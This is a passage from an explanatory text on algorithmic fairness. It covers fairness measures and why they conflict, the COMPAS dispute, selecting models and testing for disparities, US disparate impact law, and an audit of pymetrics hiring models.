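In a second study, they changed only how they evaluated each model. They could compare every racial group separately or combine all the minorities into one group, keep small groups in the test data or drop them, and test on everyone or on a subset such as one city. These choices gave 28 ways to score the same model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

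Merging groups can make a gap look smaller without changing anyone's results. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 90% for White people, 96% for Asian people and 80% for Black people, so the largest gap is 16 points. If there are equally many Asian and Black people and the developer merges them into one minority group, that group's rate is 88% and the gap shrinks to 2 points.

Simson and colleagues call it "fairness hacking" when someone picks the evaluation that makes a model look fair. It resembles the practice in science of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. An outsider who sees only the final score can't detect it. A multiverse analysis exposes it by showing where the published score falls among all the scores that reasonable evaluations would have produced. If a company reports 0.05 and most of the alternatives are above 0.5, it should justify its choice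 of evaluation. A developer can also arrive at a misleading score innocently, by trying several evaluations and stopping at the first reassuring one.

### A procedure for the search

These steps suit a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people. They involve comparing finished models and do not require training with fairness constraints, which is a separate option.

1. Before training anything, write down the fairness measure, the groups, the test population and the error tolerance. Express the tolerance in terms the business understands. For a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year, half a percentage point is 50 more wrong decisions.

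2. Divide the data into three parts, for training, comparison and confirmation, and lock the third away. Check that each part has enough people from every group. With 500 people in each of two groups and selection rates near 50% and 40%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so smaller differences between groups may be chance. Comparing two models on the same people is usually more precise, because most of their decisions agree.

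3. Train many candidates that differ in substance. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked with US mortgage data and recommend comparing families of models early, as a cheap addition or alternative to fine-tuning a single one. After that, vary the input facts, the training sample and the settings. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small, varied set of models can estimate how many people's decisions depend on the choice of model about as well as a set of roughly 2 million. That is encouraging, but finding the fairest model is a different task and may take more candidates.

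4. Discard the candidates that fall outside the tolerance, then compare the disparities of the rest on the second part of the data. If the team plans to compress the model, it should compare the compressed versions.

5. Test the chosen candidate and the most accurate one on the third part, once. If the improvement disappears, do not go on to try the runner-up on the same data, because the third part would then become another comparison set. Either keep the original model or collect new data.

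6. Record how many candidates the team trained, the range of their results, every evaluation it tried and the reason for its choice. Laufer and colleagues found that an honest search often passes over a model that later proves fairer, and the record shows what the team could have known at the time. When the model is retrained, repeat the comparison.

An invented lender with a tolerance of half a point might record the following.

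| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap on comparison data | Gap on confirmation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 82.0% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Chosen | 81.7% | 4 points | 7 points |
| Rejected, outside tolerance | 81.2% | 2 points | Not tested |

The lender should report a gap of 7 points for the chosen model. It picked that model because of its 4-point gap, so the 4-point figure is probably partly due to chance.

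## Choosing a measure of fairness

The lender at the end of the last section compared models by their gap in selection rates. If it had compared how often each model refused people who would have repaid, it might have picked a different model. Both comparisons are fairness measures, and there are many more. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven. The measures address different complaints about a decision, and a model that satisfies one usually violates another.

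### One set of loan decisions under several measures

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 500 would repay, and in group B, 300 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 240 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 140 |
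| Would default, refused | 400 | 560 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the lender approves, and the other expressions work the same way.

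Someone who complains that a group gets too few loans is comparing selection rates. Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, require that

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The model approves 500 people from group A and 380 from group B, so it fails. The impact ratio is 0.76, just under the 0.8 that US guidance treats as a warning sign.

A different complaint comes from the applicant who would have repaid and was refused, and who suspects that creditworthy people in the other group fare better. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a measure called equalized odds to address it:

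P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, and with y = 0 it compares false positive rates. The loan model passes both comparisons. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

Equal precision, or predictive parity, concerns the people the lender approved:

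P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The model fails this measure because one in five approved borrowers from A would default, compared with more than one in three from B. Applicants from A could complain that the lender took bigger risks on B, and borrowers from B could complain that the lender gave them loans they could not repay.

Calibration applies the same idea to scores instead of decisions. If S is the estimated chance of repayment, calibration within groups requires that, for every score s,

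P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

If the scores are calibrated, 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group should repay. Otherwise, a loan officer who takes the scores at face value will misjudge one group. The loan table contains no scores, but if "approved" and "refused" were the model's only two scores, they would be miscalibrated, because approved applicants have an 80% chance of repaying in group A and a 63% chance in group B.

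Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal precision. For example, a lender might approve everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9, which amounts to 400 people in each of two groups. If 300 of those approved in the first group score 0.9, compared with 100 in the second, precision is 82.5% in the first group and 67.5% in the second, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

Two further measures look at individuals. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results. For two applicants with recorded facts x and x′, their scores may differ by no more than the distance between them:

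|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

This addresses the complaint of an applicant whose colleague has nearly the same finances and got the loan. Hardt and colleagues note that choosing d is difficult. Somebody has to decide whether a year in the same job counts for as much as $1,000 in savings, and much of the dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about that decision.

Counterfactual fairness answers the applicant who says, "You would have approved me if I had been born into the other group." For a person in group A with facts x, it requires that

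P(D would be 1 if G were A | x, G = A) = P(D would be 1 if G were B | x, G = A)

The right-hand side refers to the same person as a member of B, including any changes that membership would have made to, for example, their schooling or neighborhood. Nobody can observe that person, so the lender needs a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, and the data alone may not show which model is right. Hardt and colleagues prove that the group measures cannot identify the right model either, because situations with different causes can produce identical statistics on groups, scores and outcomes.

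### Why the measures conflict

The loan model passes one group measure and fails two, and the lender cannot fix this by trying harder with the same kind of predictions. To see why, take a group of n people with base rate p, the share who would repay. The model approves TPR × p × n people who would repay and FPR × (1 − p) × n who would default. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, so the ratio of the second number to the first is (1 − precision)/precision. Rearranging gives

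FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation, with the true positive rate written as one minus the false negative rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates can match only if p/(1 − p) matches too. In the loan example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B. For the model to have 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% in B, compared with 20% in A.

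The table shows what happens in group B as the lender aims for different measures, leaving its decisions in group A alone.

| What the lender makes equal | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Impact ratio | True positive rate in B | False positive rate in B | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false positive rates | 240 | 140 | 0.76 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Precision and true positive rate | 240 | 60 | 0.60 | 80% | 8.6% | 80% |
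| Selection rate | 252 | 248 | 1.00 | 84% | 35% | 50% |

The last row assumes that the lender picks the 120 extra borrowers at random from those it had refused, so only about 12 of them would repay. The middle row is hard to achieve because raising the threshold for B would turn away good borrowers along with bad ones, so the lender would need a model that predicts better for B than for A. Even then, equalizing precision would widen the gap in approvals, lowering the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60.

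Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, a model with equal precision for each group cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. There is no conflict if the base rates are the same, or if the model makes no false positives, since precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in every group, and so must the average score of people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

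A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of those who would not. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This gives x = 1 − y for group A and x = 0.43 × (1 − y) for group B. Both x and y can be the same in the two groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

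Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a scoring system can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions. Replacing the software with people does not avoid the problem, because the proof covers any way of assigning scores. A lender could keep calibration and equalize only one kind of error, such as false negatives, but *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that this works no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions, which few applicants would consider fairer.

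### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems came out of an argument about COMPAS, the tool US courts use to predict reoffending. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Judges there used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial. A "positive" here is a rating of medium or high risk, so a false positive is someone who received that rating but was not rearrested.

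ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, from which all the figures below follow.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated a risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analyzed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*, pointing to the tool's similar precision for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the tool as well calibrated. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black people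 were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk.

Both sides calculated correctly. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with roughly equal precision was bound to have unequal error rates. According to the equation, the base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times that for white defendants, even if COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups with the same precision. The actual ratio was 1.91. Most of the remaining gap arises because the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

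Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica should not have merged the medium and high risk categories, and that the scales were meant for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. The merging made little difference to the conclusion. When ProPublica counted only the high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. The second objection is a fair defence of the tool's designers, but Broward County was using the scores on defendants awaiting trial.

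Criminal records do not explain the whole gap either. Among people who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of being rated a risk were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times higher.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, a mistake neither side noticed at the time. This inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates and precision in the table are too high. The false positive and false negative rates are barely affected, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

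### Choosing by the harm of each error

Since no model can satisfy every measure of fairness, an organization has to decide which matters most. The most natural way is to ask whom each error hurts and how badly. Baumann likewise argues that the right measure depends on the setting and on the harms different people might suffer there.

Chouldechova shows how unequal errors lead to unequal punishment. If everyone rated a risk gets a longer penalty than everyone else, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who do not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were 100 days in jail, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would spend 21 more days there on average than their white counterparts, even though the scores are calibrated.

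In lending, the corresponding harm falls on people who would have repaid but were refused, which suggests using equal true positive rates as the measure. Hardt and colleagues add an argument from incentives. When a model predicts poorly for one group, the harm normally falls on creditworthy members of that group, who are refused loans. If a lender has to approve creditworthy people at the same rate in every group, it bears more of the loss from poor predictions itself, and so has a reason to collect better data.

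One objection is that people disagree about the harms. In estimates that Chouldechova cites, missing a future offender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. The two errors also harm different people, and defendants have little say in the estimates. A measure can even hurt the people it is supposed to help. In the loan example, equal selection rates would mean that about 108 more borrowers from group B default and damage their credit. Baumann likewise found cases in which a fairness constraint left some subgroups considerably worse off. This is a reason to calculate the consequences before adopting a measure, but any other way of choosing also has consequences, even if nobody calculates them.

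Hedden's deeper objection is that unequal error rates may not be unfair at all. He imagines people who are each given a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then sent at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. The algorithm treats everyone perfectly fairly, since its prediction depends on the person's coin and never on the room.

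Now suppose that room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land as expected, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and precision is 75% in A and 60% in B. These differ because the chances in room B are closer to 50%, which makes its outcomes harder to predict. The predictions satisfy only one of the eleven measures, calibration. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though failing one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

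Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that predictions about people are troubling because they rely on how other people behaved, which the coin example leaves out. A coin's label describes that particular coin, and someone could check it by tossing the coin many times, but nobody can repeatedly release the same defendant to check a risk score. They argue that judging people by others' behaviour conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, and that making it fair may require extra conditions, such as equal error rates.

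Their reply leaves room for such conditions but does not prove that any particular one is required. It does point to a real difference between the coin example and lending. Room B has more errors because of bad luck with the coins, but a lender may make more errors in group B because it never bothered to record the facts that would separate good borrowers from bad ones there. The lender is then partly responsible for those errors. A team that finds unequal error rates should therefore investigate the cause. If it finds that one group has more borderline cases and that better data would not help, Hedden's argument applies.

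### Whether calibration is enough

Even if calibration is the measure that passes Hedden's test, a lender can easily satisfy it in an unfair way. Suppose the lender gives everyone in group B a score of 0.3. Exactly 30% of them would repay, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the lender approves only people who score above 0.5, it will refuse all 300 creditworthy applicants in B without looking at their finances. Hedden says calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

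Calibration does not guarantee that a score "means the same thing" whoever gets it, although that is the usual argument for it, according to Hu (2024) in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Every person belongs to many groups, and scores that are calibrated by race may be miscalibrated by sex, age or neighborhood. A judge cannot tell from the statistics which group is the right one for interpreting a particular person's score. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, since anyone could define a group made up of the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong.

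COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of high-risk women were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. For this estimate, ProPublica used a larger sample and a different method, so the figures do not match those of Flores and colleagues. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for everyone would have overestimated women's risk of rearrest. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

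*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether calibration is necessary either, on the grounds that people do not usually call ordinary hiring unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration. But that may be because people rarely check. Hu's objection is harder to answer, but it applies equally to error rates and the other group measures, so it gives no reason to prefer those measures to calibration. A team whose scores go to human decision-makers should check calibration for every group and combination of groups that is large enough, and should not promise that a score means the same for everyone.

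### Choosing by the reliability of the labels

Every group measure except equal selection rates compares decisions with outcomes, so it is only as reliable as the record of those outcomes. Chouldechova warns that her analysis depends on the quality of that record. COMPAS is supposed to predict offenses, but the data contain arrests. In the statistics she cites, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

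Checking a tool's fairness against arrest records can badly mislead. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. A tool that flagged exactly the people who reoffended would flag 400 in each group. An auditor using arrest records would calculate its precision as 75% in the first group and 50% in the second, and its false positive rates as 14% and 25%, and would conclude that a perfect tool was biased against the second group. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would pass on both measures while flagging 300 people from the first group and only 200 from the second.

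Missing outcomes also limit which fairness measures a lender can calculate. Laufer and colleagues point out that it can take years to learn whether someone repays. Because of selective labels, the lender in the loan table would learn this only about the people it approved. It could calculate selection rates and precision, the two measures its model fails, but not the true and false positive rates, which are equal across the groups.

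These problems are a reason to use equal selection rates, which the lender can calculate on the day it makes its decisions. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. First, a lender could satisfy the measure by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, when base rates differ, even a perfect model fails the measure. In the loan example, a model that made no mistakes would approve 500 people from A and 300 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.60, which is worse than the 0.76 of the model that errs on a fifth of applicants.

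The second objection assumes that the outcomes are trustworthy. If group B's recorded repayments are low because lenders charged its members higher interest, a model that matches the records perfectly is not a good standard of fairness. The first objection holds whether or not the outcomes are trustworthy, so equal selection rates do not prove that a team chose well within each group.

A partial solution is to compare only people who are alike in the facts that matter for the decision. Ferrara notes that comparing selection rates alone can flag a gap that comes from a legitimate difference, such as education, and can miss a bias against members of one group who match others on every relevant fact. Comparing similar people addresses both problems, unless the relevant facts themselves result from unfair treatment. For example, if one group could not get into good schools, adjusting for education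 will hide that disadvantage.

Developers can also test an algorithm against a second outcome, as the researchers who exposed the health-cost algorithm did. That algorithm's scores were close to calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness.

### Choosing by law

The law may limit an organization's choice of fairness measure. Laufer and colleagues described in 2024 how US disparate impact cases over jobs, credit and housing work. The plaintiff first shows a disparity, typically in selection rates. The company can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business need, for instance because its model predicts default reasonably well. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative. A company in these fields therefore has good reason to track selection rates, even if it doesn't consider them a good measure of fairness.

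The doctrine treats a gap in selection rates as a reason to make the company explain itself, and does not require the rates to be equal. Differences in repayment can be part of the explanation. Used this way, the measure avoids most of the objections that Hardt and colleagues raise against it as a goal. This is also a reply to critics, who can object that relying on the measure lets legal risk decide a moral question, since the loan model treats creditworthy applicants in both groups alike and still has an impact ratio that could lead to a lawsuit.

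The law can also prohibit a step that seems necessary to satisfy a fairness measure. Chouldechova considers giving Black and white defendants the same false positive rate. If precision also has to stay equal, the tool would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, which a court could do by setting a different cutoff for each group. But an employer or lender that set separate cutoffs by race could be committing disparate treatment. The law also gives little guidance outside the fields it covers. Equal selection rates make some sense for jobs, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, because the tool would have to rate equal shares of each group dangerous regardless of what their members go on to do.

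### Settling on a measure

The best place to start is the harm each error causes, because that harm is why the statistics matter. The labels then determine whether the team can measure what it wants to, and the law may require it to report a particular measure regardless of its choice. For some of the systems discussed so far, the reasoning might go as follows.

| Decision | Error that hurts most | Measure to start with | What could mislead |
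|---|---|---|---|
| Police face search | Matching an innocent person | False positive rate | Too few test photographs of some groups |
| Places in a care program | Passing over a sick patient | True positive rate | Illnesses that no doctor has recorded |
| Risk score that a judge reads | Misjudging what a score implies | Calibration, by sex and age as well as race | Arrests that do not reflect offenses |
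| Screening job applicants | Rejecting someone capable | Selection rate, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done | Real differences in qualifications |

The team should still publish the measures it did not choose. A lender that reported only its equal true positive rates would be truthful, but borrowers in group B would not learn that more than a third of those approved default. If the lender thinks approving more people who will repay justifies that default rate, it can say so and let others disagree.

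## Testing a real system for disparities

Once a team has chosen a fairness measure, it can apply the measure to the decisions its system makes about real people. The work has six steps.

1. Choose the groups to compare, including combinations such as older women.
2. Find out which group each person belongs to.
3. Decide which decisions to count together, for example all those about one job.
4. Calculate the difference between groups and how uncertain it is.
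5. Allow for the number of comparisons, because some will look bad by chance.
6. Look for the cause of any difference that remains.

In 1978, US agencies adopted a test for disparities in hiring. Researchers recently applied it to more than four million job applications that one company's software had screened.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The test comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Its best-known part, the four-fifths rule, flags a group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, or an impact ratio under 0.8. An employer with few applicants can fall below 0.8 by chance, so analysts also check whether the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-proportion z-test for this.

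Suppose two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants and selection rates s₁ and s₂. The first step is to calculate the selection rate for both groups together:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The second is to divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how large a gap chance would typically produce if both groups had the same prospects:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

When there is no real difference, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so statisticians call a result outside that range significant. Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as "adverse impact," the guidelines' term, only if the impact ratio is under 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

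| Selection rates | People per group | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 38% | 1,000 | 0.76 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 50% and 38% | 50 | 0.76 | 1.2 | No, it could be chance |
| 50% and 45% | 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | No, the ratio is above 0.8 |
| 98% and 80% | 1,000 | 0.82 | 12.9 | No, the ratio is above 0.8 |

The second row is not evidence that the system is fair. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 8 to 16 points. With 50 per group, it runs from a 31-point disadvantage to a 7-point advantage. A team needs about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

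In the last row, the system rejects 2% of one group and 20% of the other, yet passes because the rule compares selection rates, not rejection rates. A team should therefore report each group's rates and the interval around the gap, as well as whether the system passed.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), while noting that they were still in effect. It argued that they hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, planned to rescind the guidelines' main provisions in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The underlying statute, Title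 VII of the Civil Rights Act, would remain in force after a rescission, and rejected applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate impact claims under it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers that the opinion does not mean they can stop monitoring their selection tools.

The Office of Legal Counsel also cites a 2009 Supreme Court case that shows the danger of testing too late. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others, and the Court ruled that discarding them was itself illegal discrimination. A team that tests a tool on trial data, before anyone's job depends on it, can change the tool without taking a result away from anyone.

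### Combinations of groups

Comparing men with women, and then Black people with White people, can miss a disparity that affects only some combinations of sex and race. Suppose equal numbers of four groups apply for a job, and the employer selects 30% of Black women, 50% of Black men, 50% of White women and 30% of White men. The selection rate is 40% for each sex and 40% for each race, so neither comparison shows a disparity.

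Groups defined by several attributes at once quickly become small. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, so if 1,000 people apply, each combination has about 42 people on average. If an employer selects 20 of 40 people from one group and 12 of 40 from another, the impact ratio is only 0.6, but the difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.8).

Testing many small groups can also produce disparities that aren't real. The four-fifths rule compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate, which has often just been lucky. If a fair system gives everyone a 50% chance of selection and is tested on eight groups of 50 people, the luckiest group will typically end up near 60% and the unluckiest near 40%. The ratio between them is 0.67 and z is 2.0, so the fair system fails both parts of the test. A team can reduce this problem by choosing the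 comparison group before it looks at the results and by listing in advance the combinations it has reason to worry about.

### Which decisions to count together

A vendor whose software screens applicants for many employers could calculate each group's selection rate across all employers or separately for each job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of their hiring study, describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If, for example, it recommended 80% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% for finance jobs, but 50% of White applicants for each, the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance would be 0.4. Yet if each group's applicants were split evenly between the two jobs, the overall selection rate would be 50% for both groups.

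Pooling jobs can also produce a gap that no single job has, as in the earlier example of the company that hired 42 men and 18 women even though each department treated men and women alike. The guidelines call for a separate calculation for each job, which makes sense because people apply for specific jobs, but each calculation then includes fewer people.

The team should also test each stage of the process separately, because equal overall results can hide a disparity at one stage. If software recommends 50% of one group and 38% of another, and interviewers then hire 19% and 25% of those recommended, both groups have a hiring rate of 9.5%, even though the software rejected a larger share of the second group. Under Title VII, a plaintiff has to tie a disparity to a particular practice, so an employer needs to know which stage is responsible.

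### Many comparisons

A team that tests 100 jobs at a fair company can expect about five significant results by chance. Bommasani and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the average share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. It finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, then flags that result and every one before it.

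| Position in order | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The fourth result would have counted as significant if the team had tested only that job. A vendor that wants to state how many of its models have a problem should use the corrected results. The uncorrected list is more useful for deciding which models to investigate, because missing a real disparity may be worse than making an unnecessary check. Bommasani and colleagues add that a regulator might investigate a single employer based on an uncorrected result.

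### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that has applicants play 12 or 16 short online games measuring traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, about 58% of applicants on average. The researchers treat the remaining applicants as rejected because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to look at them, but they could not see what the employers did.

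The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company had earlier published its own analysis of pooled selection rates and found nothing that would count as a warning sign under US guidance. Bommasani and colleagues also found no warning signs when they pooled the data, but they did find some when they tested each position separately.

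| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough race data | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

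The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. Those 82 positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they drew many applicants. Because some people applied more than once, 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. Stanford HAI gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper those are shares of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed the screen.

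Even grouping positions by broad occupation hid the disparities in almost every occupational group. Impact ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Sex made much less difference than race. After correction, 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, 8.5% of positions had adverse impact against Black women and 9.7% against Black men, close to the figure for Black applicants overall. But those positions received 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's, compared with 26% in the test by race alone. Part of this rise may come from the method, since the highest selection rate among many groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few.

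About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages are less certain, because people who report their race may differ from people who don't, and the excluded positions could have smaller or larger disparities than the rest.

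The study does not establish Stanford HAI's further claim that such tools "increase racial bias," because it does not compare the tools' results with how the same employers would have screened the same people without the software.

### Rejected everywhere

If several employers use the same vendor, a person who applies to all of them may receive similar judgments rather than independent ones. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant is not recommended for any position they apply to.

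If ten positions each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, and did so independently, about 1 person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them. Of those who applied to four, 10% were rejected from all four, compared with 3% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues make a more careful comparison that accounts for each position's own rejection rate. They also find more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

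The way the system works explains some of this. The company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them many times. Different companies also shared some models (42 in all), although few people applied to two companies that used the same one.

Some applicants may also have been less suited to the jobs, and the study has no separate measure of ability. The researchers compare their data with an experiment led by Patrick Kline, which sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections were roughly independent. But Kline's team designed its résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers who judged independently. This makes the contrast weaker evidence against the shared vendor than it first appears.

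To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. Of the 939 people with results, none failed every model, and the least successful passed 52. In a simulation where people applied to jobs that similar applicants had applied to, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Comparing selection rates between groups would not reveal this problem, since a person can be rejected everywhere even if every group has the same rate.

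### Why the disparities remained

The disparities are puzzling because pymetrics was already trying to prevent adverse impact. The company aimed to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers whose work it funded confirmed that seven models had been constrained in this way during training, but the dataset covers 555 models. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed them, so they cannot explain why the disparities persisted.

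One possible explanation is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom the company tested the model. A model may also have passed that test partly by luck, as with the lender whose 4-point gap grew to 7 points on new data. Or the employees a client chose as examples may have come mostly from one group, and the model may have learned to favor a style of play more common in that group. Someone with access to the models could test these explanations.

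| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Calculate the impact ratio on the vendor's original test data and on actual applicants | If it falls only among applicants, the two populations differ or the first result was luck |
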